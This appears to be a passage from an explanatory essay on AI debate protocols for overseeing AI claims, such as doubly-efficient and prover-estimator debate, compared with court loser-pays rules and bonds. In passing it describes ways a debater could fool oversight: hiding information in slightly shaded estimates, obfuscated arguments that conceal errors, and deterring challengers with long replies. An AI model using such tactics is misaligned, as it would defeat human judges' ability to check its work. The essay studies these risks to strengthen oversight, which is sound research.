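When errors are hard to find, having the challenger do the reading reduces the work of catching one false claim in 20 from 220,000 units to about 40,000. When errors are easy to find, writing everything out wastes 1,000 units on each claim. With these figures, writing everything out saves work overall if errors are hard to find in more than about one claim in 19. The threshold may be different in practice because few challengers would do the 20,000-unit search at all.

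### Steps that depend on human judgment

People sometimes disagree about whether a step is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle this by having the claimant state how likely a person is to give a particular answer. In their example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It leaves out one study, estimating a 75% chance that a person would call it clearly flawed. If the challenger disputes that estimate, human raters look at the study, and the claimant wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

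The number of human judgments this takes depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small errors in such estimates. The researchers measure this sensitivity by a number K, defined so that if every probability is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K points. The number of judgments grows with K² but not with the length of the argument.

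The constants in the proof are very large. Even for K = 1, its formula requires 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million, samples of human judgment to settle one disputed step. A designer could probably use far fewer, but the theorem doesn't establish how few would be enough. If K is as large as the square root of the number of steps, the guaranteed saving disappears.

The judge also has to tolerate small errors in the estimates. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show that a debater could exploit this by shading many estimates slightly. It could still win with a correct answer while using the pattern of errors to convey information about something the judge never asked about. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest testing for errors that persist across rounds, which gives the judge more work.

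### When the argument is too long to write

Doubly-efficient debate covers only arguments that a person could check by reading them from beginning to end, given enough time. The original debate proposal by Irving and colleagues could in theory also handle exponentially long arguments.

Barnes and Christiano think that many important decisions fall outside this limit. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert may be relying on experience with many similar cases, much as a model relies on what it learned from large amounts of data. A coding agent might rightly prefer one design because similar ones have caused fewer failures, yet be unable to show from the code that it is better. If it must write everything out, it either loses despite making a correct claim or stops making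 such claims.

Doubly-efficient debate also relies on both debaters predicting human judgments very accurately. If they share a mistaken idea of what people would say, the challenger may fail to challenge the faulty step.

### How little the judge has to read

Where the claimant can write everything out, the judge needs to read remarkably little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. They model a computation as a circuit of logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The claimant writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the number of that gate, its output and its two inputs, which comes to

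log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits

For a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, and doubling the size of the computation adds only one more. This can't be improved much, because the judge must read at least about log₂ *n* bits to answer any question that depends on all *n* bits of the input. Letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most a few bits.

The 2026 paper also allows a direct comparison with the outline rule. Suppose the million gates form 1,000 layers. The debaters can start from the final output and work backward, with one of them picking a gate in each layer. Together they write only about 1,000 bits, but the judge has to read all of them. If the claimant writes everything out instead, it produces a million bits and the judge reads 23.

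These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is still unknown whether debates between real language models would need so little reading. Bits are also a poor measure of a person's effort, since judging one step of a legal or scientific argument can take an hour. In the worked case, the judge already spends only 10 units on a dispute. More efficient judging can't reduce the 2,000 units that the claimant and challenger spend on writing and reading, which make up almost all of the remaining effort.

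### Doing without the challenger

A written-out argument still needs a challenger that is about as capable as the claimant and has a reason to object. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the challenger and have the claimant convince the judge directly. One of their methods works as follows:

1. The claimant lists every question on which its argument relies on human judgment, along with the answers. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it can't change the list later.
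2. It proves cryptographically that the computation, given those answers, leads to the claimed result.
3. The judge picks entries at random, the claimant reveals them, and the judge checks the answers with people.

This works if the computation is robust, meaning that the result stays the same even when a small fraction of the answers is wrong. A claimant can then reach a false result only by getting more than that fraction wrong, and random checks will probably find one of the wrong answers. If the result can withstand 5% wrong answers, the method uses 40 checks, however long the list is, and a false claim has at most a 13% chance of passing. Repeating the checks lowers that chance.

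Chen and colleagues also cover the case in which the answers come from a source, such as a database, that can be represented by a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at relatively few points, so a single random check nearly always exposes a false one.

Some condition like this is unavoidable, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no method of this kind works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

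Removing the challenger also removes spurious objections and the work of searching for errors. The claimant has to do the work of proving every claim, much as in Base's new system. The coding agent's claim is false because of a single wrong step. If that step is mechanical, the claimant can't produce a valid proof. But if it is a matter of judgment, such as whether a function does what the customer wanted, the computation isn't robust, and 40 random checks among 1,000 judgments would miss the error 96% of the time.

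Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This would help with careless answers, but probably not with a bad design decision that everything else depends on. Their method also requires the judge to have an exact description of the computation, and they leave open what to do when people can't describe how to perform the task at all.

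## Making the claimant show that the doubts are wrong

A challenger that can't find the error in a long argument may still have a fair idea of how likely each part is to be wrong. A reviewer who finds all of a program's logic in one giant function can be nearly sure that it has bugs without being able to point to one. In prover-estimator debate, the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the challenger only has to give such probabilities. The claimant must then pick one, say whether it is too high or too low, and be right. If neither side can find a flaw, the challenger wins.

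This puts the burden on the claimant, as Hay and Spier's rule narrowly did for errors that are hard to find. Unlike in doubly-efficient debate, the claimant doesn't have to write out the whole argument. Instead, it splits its claim into a few subclaims, follows one of them, and splits that one again.

### The rounds

The claimant (the "prover") first answers a yes-or-no question, and the challenger (the "estimator") states how likely it thinks a yes is. Each round then has six steps:

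1. The claimant says whether the challenger's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. It splits the current claim into subclaims. A rule agreed in advance determines when they make the claim true, for instance when all of them hold or when most of them do.
3. The challenger gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
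4. A random draw with those probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the rule turns the marks into a 1 (true) or a 0 (false) for the current claim.
5. If the claimant said "too low," its reward is that result minus the challenger's earlier probability. If it said "too high," the sign is reversed, and if it said "about right," it gets nothing.
6. The claimant picks one subclaim for the next round.

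The draw tests whether the challenger's probabilities are consistent. Suppose the challenger gave the claim 20% and then gives the subclaims probabilities that together make the claim 70% likely. A claimant that said "too low" earns the gap, 0.5, on average, and the challenger loses the same amount. After the last split, a human judge decides the one small claim that remains, and both rewards depend in the same way on the gap between the judge's answer and the challenger's probability.

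### One error among ten subclaims

Suppose that a claim is true only if all ten of its subclaims are true, that one of them is false, and that neither side knows which. The challenger gives the claim a probability of 0 but gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true.

These numbers are consistent only if no two subclaims can be false together. If the ten subclaims were independent and each 90% likely, the claim would be 35% likely. The challenger gives the first subclaim a probability of 9/10, the second 8/9 if the first is true, the third 7/8 if the first two are true, and so on down to 0 for the tenth. The product is 0, so no draw makes the claim true and the claimant can't exploit an inconsistency.

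The claimant's other hope is to find a subclaim on which 90% is wrong. If it picks one at random and says "too low," it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" also averages zero. Hiding the error again one level down doesn't help either. The doubt on each part falls to 1/100, and a random guess still averages zero.

A claimant that knew where the error was could do much better, gaining a certain 0.1 by picking any of the nine sound subclaims, or 0.9 by picking the false one and saying "too high." The rule therefore works only if the challenger knows roughly what the claimant knows. Irving states this condition in the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a plain account of the protocol. Irving expects the condition to hold if the two are similar models and the challenger can see the claimant's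 context or its reasoning, but not if the claimant is a stronger model.

### How far small doubts can reach

An honest claimant can face the same ten doubts. Even if all ten subclaims are true, a dishonest challenger can give each one a probability of 0.9, which is wrong by only 0.1, and call the claim that needs them all certainly false. Honest claimants therefore need arguments that small doubts about each subclaim can't overturn.

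The researchers measure this with a number, ρ (rho). An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities can change the claim's probability by at most ρ × ε.

Suppose the claim that a drug works counts as true if more than half of 60 studies are sound and favorable, and 40 are. Ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. A challenger that can assign each study at most a 1% chance of being wrong does the most damage by saying that studies fail together. It can say there is a 4% chance that ten of the 40, chosen at random, are all wrong. Each study then has a 1% chance of being wrong (4% × 10/40), while the claim has a 4% chance, so the ratio ρ is 4. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) derives the same value for a majority vote in which two-thirds of the votes are favorable.

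If only 31 of the 60 studies were favorable, a single failure would overturn the claim and ρ would be 31. When a claim holds only if every subclaim is true, ρ equals the number of subclaims.

The main theorem in the first version of the protocol, from June 2025, was wrong. That version defined stability as a limit on the challenger's error about each subclaim, given how the earlier subclaims had turned out. The corrected definition limits the challenger's overall error about each subclaim.

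In the drug example, the old limit would exclude the challenger's best strategy, which raises the stated doubt about the next study from 1% to about 23% once one study has failed. If the doubt had to stay at 1% after every failure, the chance of ten failures would be below one in 100 billion, and the argument would look almost impossible to undermine. But when an error appears only after a rare failure, the claimant benefits from it only about as often as that failure occurs, so the old limit gave honest claimants protection that the game didn't enforce.

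Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they co-wrote the July 2026 revision. The fix makes the requirement more realistic but weakens the guarantee. The first theorem assumed arguments in which an error at least halved between the subclaims and the claim. Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 if the subclaims matter at all, so in the worst case an error doesn't shrink before it reaches the claim.

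### Rewards that grow each round

The designer sets a limit on ρ in advance and multiplies the stakes by that number from one stage to the next. With a limit of 4 and three rounds of splitting, they are:

| Stage | Stake |
|---|---|
| First answer | 1/256 |
| First round | 1/64 |
| Second round | 1/16 |
| Third round | 1/4 |
| Human judgment | 1 |

In the first stage, a random draw using the challenger's initial probability gives a yes or a no, and the claimant receives 1/256 if its answer matches the draw.

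Suppose the claimant is right, but the challenger falsely gives the claimant's answer zero probability. This saves the challenger 1/256. To stay consistent, it must then misjudge at least one subclaim by 1/4, one of that subclaim's parts by 1/16, and the final small claim by 1/64. The judge decides that last claim at full stakes, so the challenger loses 1/64, four times what the lie saved. Giving up the lie earlier doesn't help. If the challenger contradicts itself completely in the first round, for example, it loses 1/64 there. A false doubt can shrink by at most a factor of four per round, and the stakes grow by the same factor.

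An honest claimant whose arguments are ρ-stable, and who can answer every subclaim, therefore earns an average of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

against any challenger, where *d* is the number of rounds. This property is called completeness. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the guaranteed reward is 1/4⁴, or 1/256.

The matching property, soundness, limits what a dishonest claimant can earn. For any strategy the claimant adopts, there is a challenger that keeps its average reward below

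P(claimant's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

The average is over all training questions, and η is a small error that the challenger can reduce by computing more. A claimant that is right 80% of the time earns less than 0.8/256 + η. It does worse than an honest claimant if η is at most 0.2/256, or 1/1,280.

Soundness doesn't require a stable argument, so a claimant can't gain by making its argument fragile. The formulas also let the developer check whether training has worked by looking at the claimant's average reward. If that average stays below the guaranteed level, the developer has no reason to trust the answers.

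In practice the gap may be hard to see. The stakes reach 1, while the average rewards of the honest claimant and the one that is right 80% of the time differ by 1/1,280. If rewards varied by about 0.1 from one debate to the next, it would take about 65,000 debates for that gap to reach two standard errors. Multiplying all the rewards by 1,000 wouldn't help, because it would multiply the noise too. With noise still at 0.1, one more round of splitting would raise the number of debates needed to about a million.

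### Honest arguments that look dishonest

The coding agent's argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. If the agent splits it into ten parts at each of three levels, ρ is 10 at every level. Suppose the designer has set the stakes for a ρ of 4. A dishonest challenger can then give a correct claim a probability of 0 and divide the doubt evenly, putting 1/10 on each part at the first level, 1/100 at the second and 1/1,000 at the third. The judge confirms the final step and the agent earns 1/1,000.

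That is about a quarter of the 1/256 it should have earned. To the developer, an agent that is always right looks like one that is right a quarter of the time. Setting the stakes for a ρ of 10 restores the guarantee, but lowers the guaranteed amount from 1/256 to 1/10,000.

The researchers accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish a true argument of this kind from an obfuscated one. They also point out that the claimant needs only one stable argument, however many unstable ones exist. Reviewers who can't find a bug by reading can often guess where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. If an agent supports its code change with many overlapping tests, none of them decisive, its case can withstand a small doubt about each. This approach seems promising for claims about ordinary program behavior, but much less so for a claim that a program has no security holes, since one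 overlooked hole makes that claim false.

Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, objected in the comments on the 2025 account that the stability requirement excludes any proof in which every step has to be right. Barnes also noted that the protocol doesn't solve the examples used to introduce the problem. The difficulty was to recognize the honest arguments among those that might be obfuscated, since one could always avoid being fooled by rejecting them all.

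The corrected version allows such proofs in principle, because errors may now grow as they move up the argument. But the guaranteed reward falls so fast that Barnes's point still largely holds. Unlike blanket rejection, the protocol can accept stable arguments even if the challenger can't check their parts. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments, and Irving agreed with Barnes that the work shouldn't change anyone's view of the problem very much.

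A stable argument can also rest on a bad rule. If all 60 drug studies relied on the same faulty blood test, a majority of them would prove no more than a single study. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how well a human judge could tell whether several pieces of evidence are independent.

Systematic mistakes by the judge are even harder to handle. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, imagined people who always rate gloomy claims as unlikely. Since the claimant writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, it can steer the debate toward the ones people get wrong. The challenger may contradict itself if it predicts the biased answers, and will disagree with the judge if it tells the truth. Irving called this a big issue and thought a better protocol might solve only part of it.

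### What the challenger has to compute

An obfuscated argument takes its author very little work, so the rule is fair only if answering it doesn't take the challenger vastly more. The proof measures the challenger's work as the number of operations in a circuit, each of which may consult the claimant's own model. The number grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split and *n* the length of the question. The steep part is the dependence on *q*:

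| Subclaims per split | q × 2^(3q) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 128 |
| 5 | 163,840 |
| 6 | 1,572,864 |
| 10 | About 11 billion |

The work grows so fast because the challenger has to state a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations. The accuracy term multiplies the work by another 1.6 million when η is 1/1,280.

To keep arguments stable and limit the resources a challenger needs, a designer therefore has to keep each split small. With sixty drug studies in one split, the factor would have 56 digits. Six studies, four of them favorable, have the same ρ of 4 and need a factor of only about 1.6 million. The proof guarantees that these factors are enough, but nobody has shown that a challenger needs that much.

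The proof's second limitation matters more for training. The proof constructs the challenger by repeatedly correcting its probabilities wherever the claimant could tell them apart from the truth. That procedure needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. The proof shows that a good challenger of limited size exists, but ordinary training has to find one. The researchers recommend updating the challenger several times for each update of the claimant, because soundness assumes a challenger that has adapted to the claimant it faces.

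### Picking a subclaim at random

In October 2026, four of the researchers behind the revised protocol published a simpler one. Li and colleagues have the claimant label each subclaim true or false, without giving probabilities. The challenger can then show that the argument's ρ is above the agreed limit, in which case the claimant loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, using weights it computes from the structure of the argument, and the next round continues from there.

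In the drug example, suppose the claimant falsely says that 40 of the 60 studies are favorable. If the claim is false, at most 30 are, so at least ten of the 40 labels are wrong. Checking one of the 40 at random finds a wrong label at least a quarter of the time. Over *d* rounds, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d, which is 1/64 for three rounds with a ρ of 4.

This challenger needs to know only how the argument fits together, not what the claimant knows. The guarantee holds for each question instead of on average, and honesty is the best strategy for either side whatever the other does. These are considerable improvements for training.

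A dishonest claimant still survives a single debate up to 63 times in 64. To catch a false claim with 90% probability, the parties would have to hold 147 debates. At 10 units per judgment, this takes 1,470 units of the judge's time, compared with 10,000 for checking all 1,000 steps. For the coding agent's fragile argument, the chance of catching a false claim is only 1 in 1,000 per debate, so reaching 90% would take about 2,300 debates and 23,000 units, more than twice the work of checking every step.

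Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on such arguments. A protocol whose only information about human judgment comes from answers to questions needs on the order of ρ^d questions. A designer can change who picks the subclaim and who states the doubts, but a claim that depends on every step will still take a lot of work to defend or to check.

### A first attempt at training

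The theorems don't show whether real models can learn to play the game. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play it with reinforcement learning and found that neither side learned much.

The claimant and the challenger started as separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an openly available language model with a billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test whose passages are often several thousand words long. The claimant argued that a given answer was correct and split that claim into subclaims. Two larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, using a majority vote over several checks.

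Training ran for up to 100 iterations. In each one, Guan and Hou adjusted the challenger to improve its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it gives and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better, and a challenger that always gives 50% scores 0.25. Every fifth iteration, they also updated the claimant, rewarding it for bringing out subclaims that the challenger had misjudged and for splits that led to correct final answers.

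The challenger's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no clear upward trend, and its Brier score fluctuated. The claimant's average reward was mostly negative. Its behavior barely changed from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one model's output probabilities differ from another's.

Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, with rewards near zero. The largest took four days to run 120 iterations. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were only loosely connected to the claim they were supposed to support, and the challenger answered close to 50% at every level even though it had access to the passage.

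Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural because the incentives in the theory don't match what models learn through gradient-based training. Their evidence is too weak to support this, since the smallest claimant was updated once every five iterations and received at most 20 updates. A model that has barely changed hasn't settled on any strategy, so it is also hard to accept their statement that the agents learned to exploit the challenger's weaknesses.

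They describe two comparison systems, one that answers directly and one that debates in the conventional way, but report no scores for either. Without those scores, it is hard to tell whether the game was flawed or the reading task was too difficult. The sample debate suggests that difficulty played a large part, because the claimant could barely write relevant subclaims, while completeness assumes that it can also answer them.

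In the theory, the challenger learns only from winning and losing, and the judge decides one small claim per debate. Guan and Hou changed the rewards by having the larger models label the subclaims and training the challenger directly on those labels. This ought to make the challenger's job easier, so its failure to improve is the most informative result in the experiment. The whole protocol depends on the challenger assigning good probabilities to loosely worded statements about a long text, which may well be hard to learn.

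However, the game was no longer zero-sum, and Guan and Hou describe no stakes that grow from round to round, so the claimant's negative rewards can't be compared with the guaranteed 1/ρ^(d+1). Guan and Hou also acknowledge that they kept the debates shallow and never tested an obfuscated argument, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the rule defeats obfuscation.

Their plan for a better test seems right. They would first check that the judging models give stable answers, then train the challenger alone on well-formed subclaims until its Brier score improves on new subclaims, and only then train the two sides against each other. Models far stronger than Llama 1B are now available, so the second step should show fairly quickly whether a challenger can learn to state useful doubts.

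## Making the loser pay in court

A challenger that loses nothing by objecting may as well object whenever it has a slim chance of winning. Courts have the same problem with plaintiffs. Legislators have tried several ways of making plaintiffs pay for failed suits, and economists have measured some of the effects.

Most American courts follow the American rule, under which each side pays its own lawyers whoever wins. Under the English rule, common in other Western countries, the loser pays both sides' costs. Under one-way shifting, only one side has to pay the other's costs if it loses. If the rule protects plaintiffs, a losing defendant pays for both sides, while a losing plaintiff pays only its own lawyers.

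A court can also order security for costs, which requires the plaintiff to deposit money or provide a guarantee before the case continues. If the suit fails, the defendant collects its costs from that security. The deposit works much like a bond in a rollup.

### Which suits each rule brings to court

Shavell's *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial* (1981), later published as *Suit, Settlement, and Trial* (1982), assumes that plaintiffs sue when their expected award is at least as large as their expected costs. Let *p* be the plaintiff's chance of winning, *x* the plaintiff's legal costs and *y* the defendant's. In Shavell's examples, *x* is $1,000 and *y* is $1,500.

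A strong but small suit with a 90% chance of winning $1,000 is worth $900 on average. A weak but large one with a 10% chance of winning $15,000 is worth $1,500.

| Rule | Plaintiff's expected costs | Strong small suit, worth $900 | Weak large suit, worth $1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | x | $1,000, doesn't sue | $1,000, sues |
| English | (1 − p)(x + y) | $250, sues | $2,250, doesn't sue |
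| One-way, protecting plaintiffs | (1 − p)x | $100, sues | $900, sues |
| One-way, protecting defendants | x + (1 − p)y | $1,150, doesn't sue | $2,350, doesn't sue |

The English rule makes suing cheaper than the American rule does when *p* is above y/(x + y), which is 60% here, and more expensive when *p* is below it.

Making the loser pay also makes settlement harder when the plaintiff rates its chances higher than the defendant does. Suppose $10,000 is at stake, and the plaintiff thinks it has a 72% chance of winning while the defendant puts that chance at 50%. Their estimates of the expected award differ by $2,200. Under the American rule, they settle because doing so saves them $2,500 in combined costs. Under the English rule, the loser pays the full $2,500, so the plaintiff expects to pay $700 and the defendant $1,250. They go to trial because these expected costs total $1,950, which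 is less than the $2,200 difference.

A loser-pays rule favors suits that are likely to win, but a suit's chance of winning is a poor guide to whether it does any good. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, describes accidents that cost each victim $1,000, where suing costs $3,000 and defending costs $2,000. Victims don't sue, so potential injurers don't take a $10 precaution that would cut the risk of an accident from 10% to 1%. Loser-pays would solve this if victims were sure to win, since suing would then cost them nothing.

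In another of Shavell's examples, the loss is $10,000 and no precaution can prevent it. Victims sue at a legal cost of $5,000 per case, but the suits make nobody safer. Loser-pays does not discourage these suits, because the plaintiffs win them. An AI challenger that collected its costs for every valid objection could likewise spend its time pointing out spelling mistakes in a program's comments.

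### Suits that pay because defending is expensive

*A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) shows how a plaintiff can profit from a suit that both sides know is nearly worthless. Filing the suit costs the plaintiff $25. A trial would cost the plaintiff another $100 for a 1% chance of winning $1,000, so the plaintiff would not go through with one. But the defendant loses $1,000 by default if they ignore the suit, and answering it costs them $200. If the plaintiff offers to settle for $180, the defendant does best to pay.

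Under the English rule, the plaintiff never files, knowing that the defendant would spend the $200 and get it back after the plaintiff withdrew.

The English rule also helps plaintiffs who have good cases for small sums. Rosenberg and Shavell describe a plaintiff with a 70% chance of winning $300 and trial costs of $250. This suit isn't worth taking to trial under the American rule either, so the plaintiff can get no more than the $200 the nuisance plaintiff could. By their formula, this plaintiff could demand the full $300 under the English rule.

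Kozel and Rosenberg (2004), in *Solving the Nuisance-Value Settlement Problem*, point out that defendants can do the same with a baseless defense. They propose mandatory summary judgment, a review of the merits without a full trial. Judges would have more work, but the innocent side would no longer have to choose between paying to litigate and paying to settle.

An AI claimant that can't pay to settle may still be able to concede. If answering an unsupported objection takes more work than winning is worth, the claimant does better to give up a correct claim, and the challenger wins with an objection it could never have defended.

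### Florida's experiment

Florida switched to the English rule for medical malpractice suits in 1980, at the urging of the state's doctors, and repealed it in 1985. By then the doctors opposed it because they thought it had driven up legal spending. In 1983 one doctor had faced a multimillion-dollar bill for a plaintiff's lawyers.

Edward Snyder and James Hughes compared about 8,050 Florida claims, two-thirds of them under the English rule, and added some older claims from the 1970s. Helland and Yoon (2014), in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, later returned to the state's archive of 59,573 claims. They kept only claims that plaintiffs had filed in court and for which the injury and the filing fell under the same rule. The table gives their results beside the earlier ones, as Helland and Yoon report them.

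| Outcome | Snyder and Hughes, English rule | Snyder and Hughes, American rule | Helland and Yoon, English rule | Helland and Yoon, American rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff dropped the claim | 53.9% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 35.6% |
| Parties settled, if not dropped | 87.6% | 81.1% | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| Plaintiff won, if tried | 21.6% | 11.4% | 25.2% | 17.1% |

In Snyder and Hughes's figures, the share of all claims that reached trial fell from about 10.7% to 5.7%. In Helland and Yoon's, it rose from about 13% to 17%, counting cases that a judge decided without a full trial. The levels differ partly because Snyder and Hughes included claims that never reached a court. But when Helland and Yoon added such claims and used the same years, plaintiffs still dropped fewer claims under the English rule (49.6%) than without it (57.7%). Helland and Yoon suspect that claims from the 1970s, when fewer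 cases settled, distorted the earlier comparison of settlements.

Snyder and Hughes also found that defense costs rose by $13,214 per trial and $7,632 per settled case, in 1980 dollars, but Helland and Yoon couldn't establish an increase in either.

Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, found that plaintiffs who went to trial won more often under the English rule, where the loser pays the winner's legal costs, than under the American rule, where each side pays its own. Winning plaintiffs also received more on average, $321,346 compared with $215,828. They conclude that the claims that reached trial under the English rule must have been better ones.

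Comparing awards directly can mislead if the English rule sends extra cases to trial. Helland and Yoon estimated that about a fifth of the trials under it were extra. To get the smallest possible effect, they assumed these cases had received the largest awards and excluded them. The median award was still $334,639, compared with $225,071 under the American rule, in 2011 dollars. The same method did not establish whether the average award had increased. The published version of their study, *Estimating the Effects of the English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, confirms that both mean and median settlements also rose.

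Better claims are the most plausible explanation for the higher win rate, since Shavell's model predicts that loser-pays will encourage strong suits and discourage weak ones. Plaintiffs seem to have agreed, as many patients injured in 1984 filed suit in August and September 1985, just before the English rule ended. But we can't tell from a higher win rate whether the missing suits were baseless or only hard to prove. And if Snyder and Hughes are right about spending, some plaintiffs may have won because they could afford to spend more on their cases.

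Other studies have also found that people spend more when somebody else may have to pay. *An Experimental Analysis of the Structure of Legal Fees* (Coughlan and Plott) reports a laboratory experiment in which the English rule led to fewer trials but so much more spending on each that the average dispute cost more. *'No Win, No Fee', Cost-Shifting and the Costs of Civil Litigation* (Fenn, Grembi and Rickman, 2017) examines a change in 2000 that let British plaintiffs pass additional costs on to losing defendants, after which costs rose by about 25% in claims against employers.

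### England's one-way protection

Before April 2013, if an English plaintiff had bought insurance against having to pay the other side's costs, a losing defendant had to pay for the insurance too. The government then ended this rule for most suits. For personal injury suits it introduced one-way cost shifting instead, so a plaintiff who loses normally owes the defendant nothing. A plaintiff loses this protection if the court finds them "fundamentally dishonest".

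The Ministry of Justice's *Post-Implementation Review of Part 2 of LASPO* (2019) reports that injury claims in the county courts fell by 13%, from 158,000 in the year before the change to 137,000 in the year after. The fall looks larger than it was because law firms had rushed to file early, and a web portal for small claims was also keeping cases out of court. The review relies mainly on Fenn and Rickman's analysis of claims that settled within two years. The costs plaintiffs recovered fell by about 8% in injury claims above £25,000 and 10% in medical negligence claims, and both kinds of claim became about 9% less likely to lead to court proceedings.

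This can't be credited to one-way shifting, because the government also stopped plaintiffs' lawyers from charging success fees to the losing side. One barrister who used to accept cases with a 50% chance of winning now wanted 70%. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, thought one-way shifting had made very little difference, according to the Law Gazette. Still, protecting plaintiffs from the other side's costs didn't lead to a surge in lawsuits, perhaps because their own lawyers, who were paid only if they won, had become more selective.

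The exception for dishonesty also caused problems. Plaintiffs' lawyers told the ministry that defendants now hinted at dishonesty in a large share of cases, because proving it was the main way to recover their costs. Neither side offered figures. Similarly, if a developer penalized only objections made in bad faith, claimants might accuse every challenger of bad faith, and the judge would also have to decide what the challenger knew.

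In April 2023 the government narrowed the protection. Defendants can now deduct costs they are owed from a settlement they have agreed to pay, as the Law Gazette reported.

### Plaintiffs who are poor, cautious or unsure

Shavell's basic comparison assumes that people care only about average outcomes. To show the effect of caution, he imagines a plaintiff with $5,000 who values wealth by its square root, so that losing a dollar hurts more than gaining one helps. The suit is for $10,000, with the same legal costs as before. The table extends his example to the English rule and to a plaintiff with only $2,500, and gives the minimum chance of winning at which each plaintiff would sue.

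| Plaintiff | American rule | English rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about averages | 10% | 20% |
| Cautious, with $5,000 | 13.5% | 29% |
| Cautious, with $2,500 | 16% | 45% |

Losing under the English rule would take everything from the poorest of the three. Many of the suits that loser-pays discourages are therefore honest ones brought by people with modest savings.

A plaintiff with no savings has little to fear, since the defendant can't collect. The nuisance suit then works again, because the defendant never gets the $200 back. Courts could stop it by requiring the plaintiff to deposit money for the defendant's costs in advance, known as security for costs, but this would also shut out an honest plaintiff who couldn't raise the deposit.

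Being right doesn't help a plaintiff much if the court may not agree. A patient may be certain that a surgeon was careless but think there is only a 50% chance that the court will find so. With Shavell's figures, her expected costs are $1,250 under the English rule and $1,000 under the American rule.

### What carries over to a trained model

Poverty has no real counterpart in training, though a cap on words or computing time comes closest. A model can't go bankrupt, so there is no need for security for costs.

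Risk aversion probably matters less for AI challengers than for people. Standard reinforcement learning favors whatever earns the most reward on average, however widely the results vary. But training can still produce behavior that looks like caution. A challenger that loses its first few objections and is penalized heavily might stop objecting, and so never learn that good objections win.

Challengers in AI oversight also face uncertain verdicts, because AI judges make mistakes. Suppose the challenger spends 200 units exposing an error in the coding agent's program and the agent spends 1,000 defending it. Shavell's critical level is then 1,000/1,200, or 83%. If the judge upholds valid objections less often than that, an honest challenger expects to pay more under loser-pays than if each side paid for its own work. The agent could also deter challengers by writing longer replies, since each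 extra unit adds to what a losing challenger owes. The English rule makes losers pay only up to a reasonable limit, and an AI version would need a limit too.

Even with a perfect judge, a loser-pays rule covers only a small part of the challenger's costs. In the worked case, the challenger spends 4,000 units for each error it finds. The claimant that made the error would reimburse only the 200 units spent on that claim, leaving the challenger to bear the other 3,800.

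## Setting a bond for challenges

Making the loser pay covers little of a challenger's work, so a system that depends on challengers has to reward a successful challenge with far more than that challenge cost. Rollups take the reward from the claimant's bond, and many also require a bond from the challenger.

If the reward for challenging a claim is too small, claims go unchecked, but a large reward attracts objections to correct claims. A small bond lets people object just to cause delay, while a large one deters honest challengers.

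### What the reward and the bond have to cover

Checking a claim pays only if the chance of an error, multiplied by the reward, exceeds the cost of checking. This condition gives the 4,000 units that a challenger needs in the worked case. *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes a system of bonded disputes between AI agents and uses the same condition to set the claimant's minimum bond.

Once a challenger knows that a claim is false, its main risk is the judge. Suppose the judge errs with probability *e*, the reward is *R*, the challenger's bond is *D*, and finding and showing the error costs *c*. An honest challenge is worthwhile if

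(1 − e)R − eD > c

Suppose a challenger has a probability e = 0.1 of losing its bond, otherwise receives a reward R = 500, and spends c = 200 on the challenge either way. With a bond of 1,000, it gains 450 − 100 − 200 = 150 on average. With a bond of 3,000, it loses 50 on average. It breaks even at 2,500, so any higher bond gives it an expected loss.

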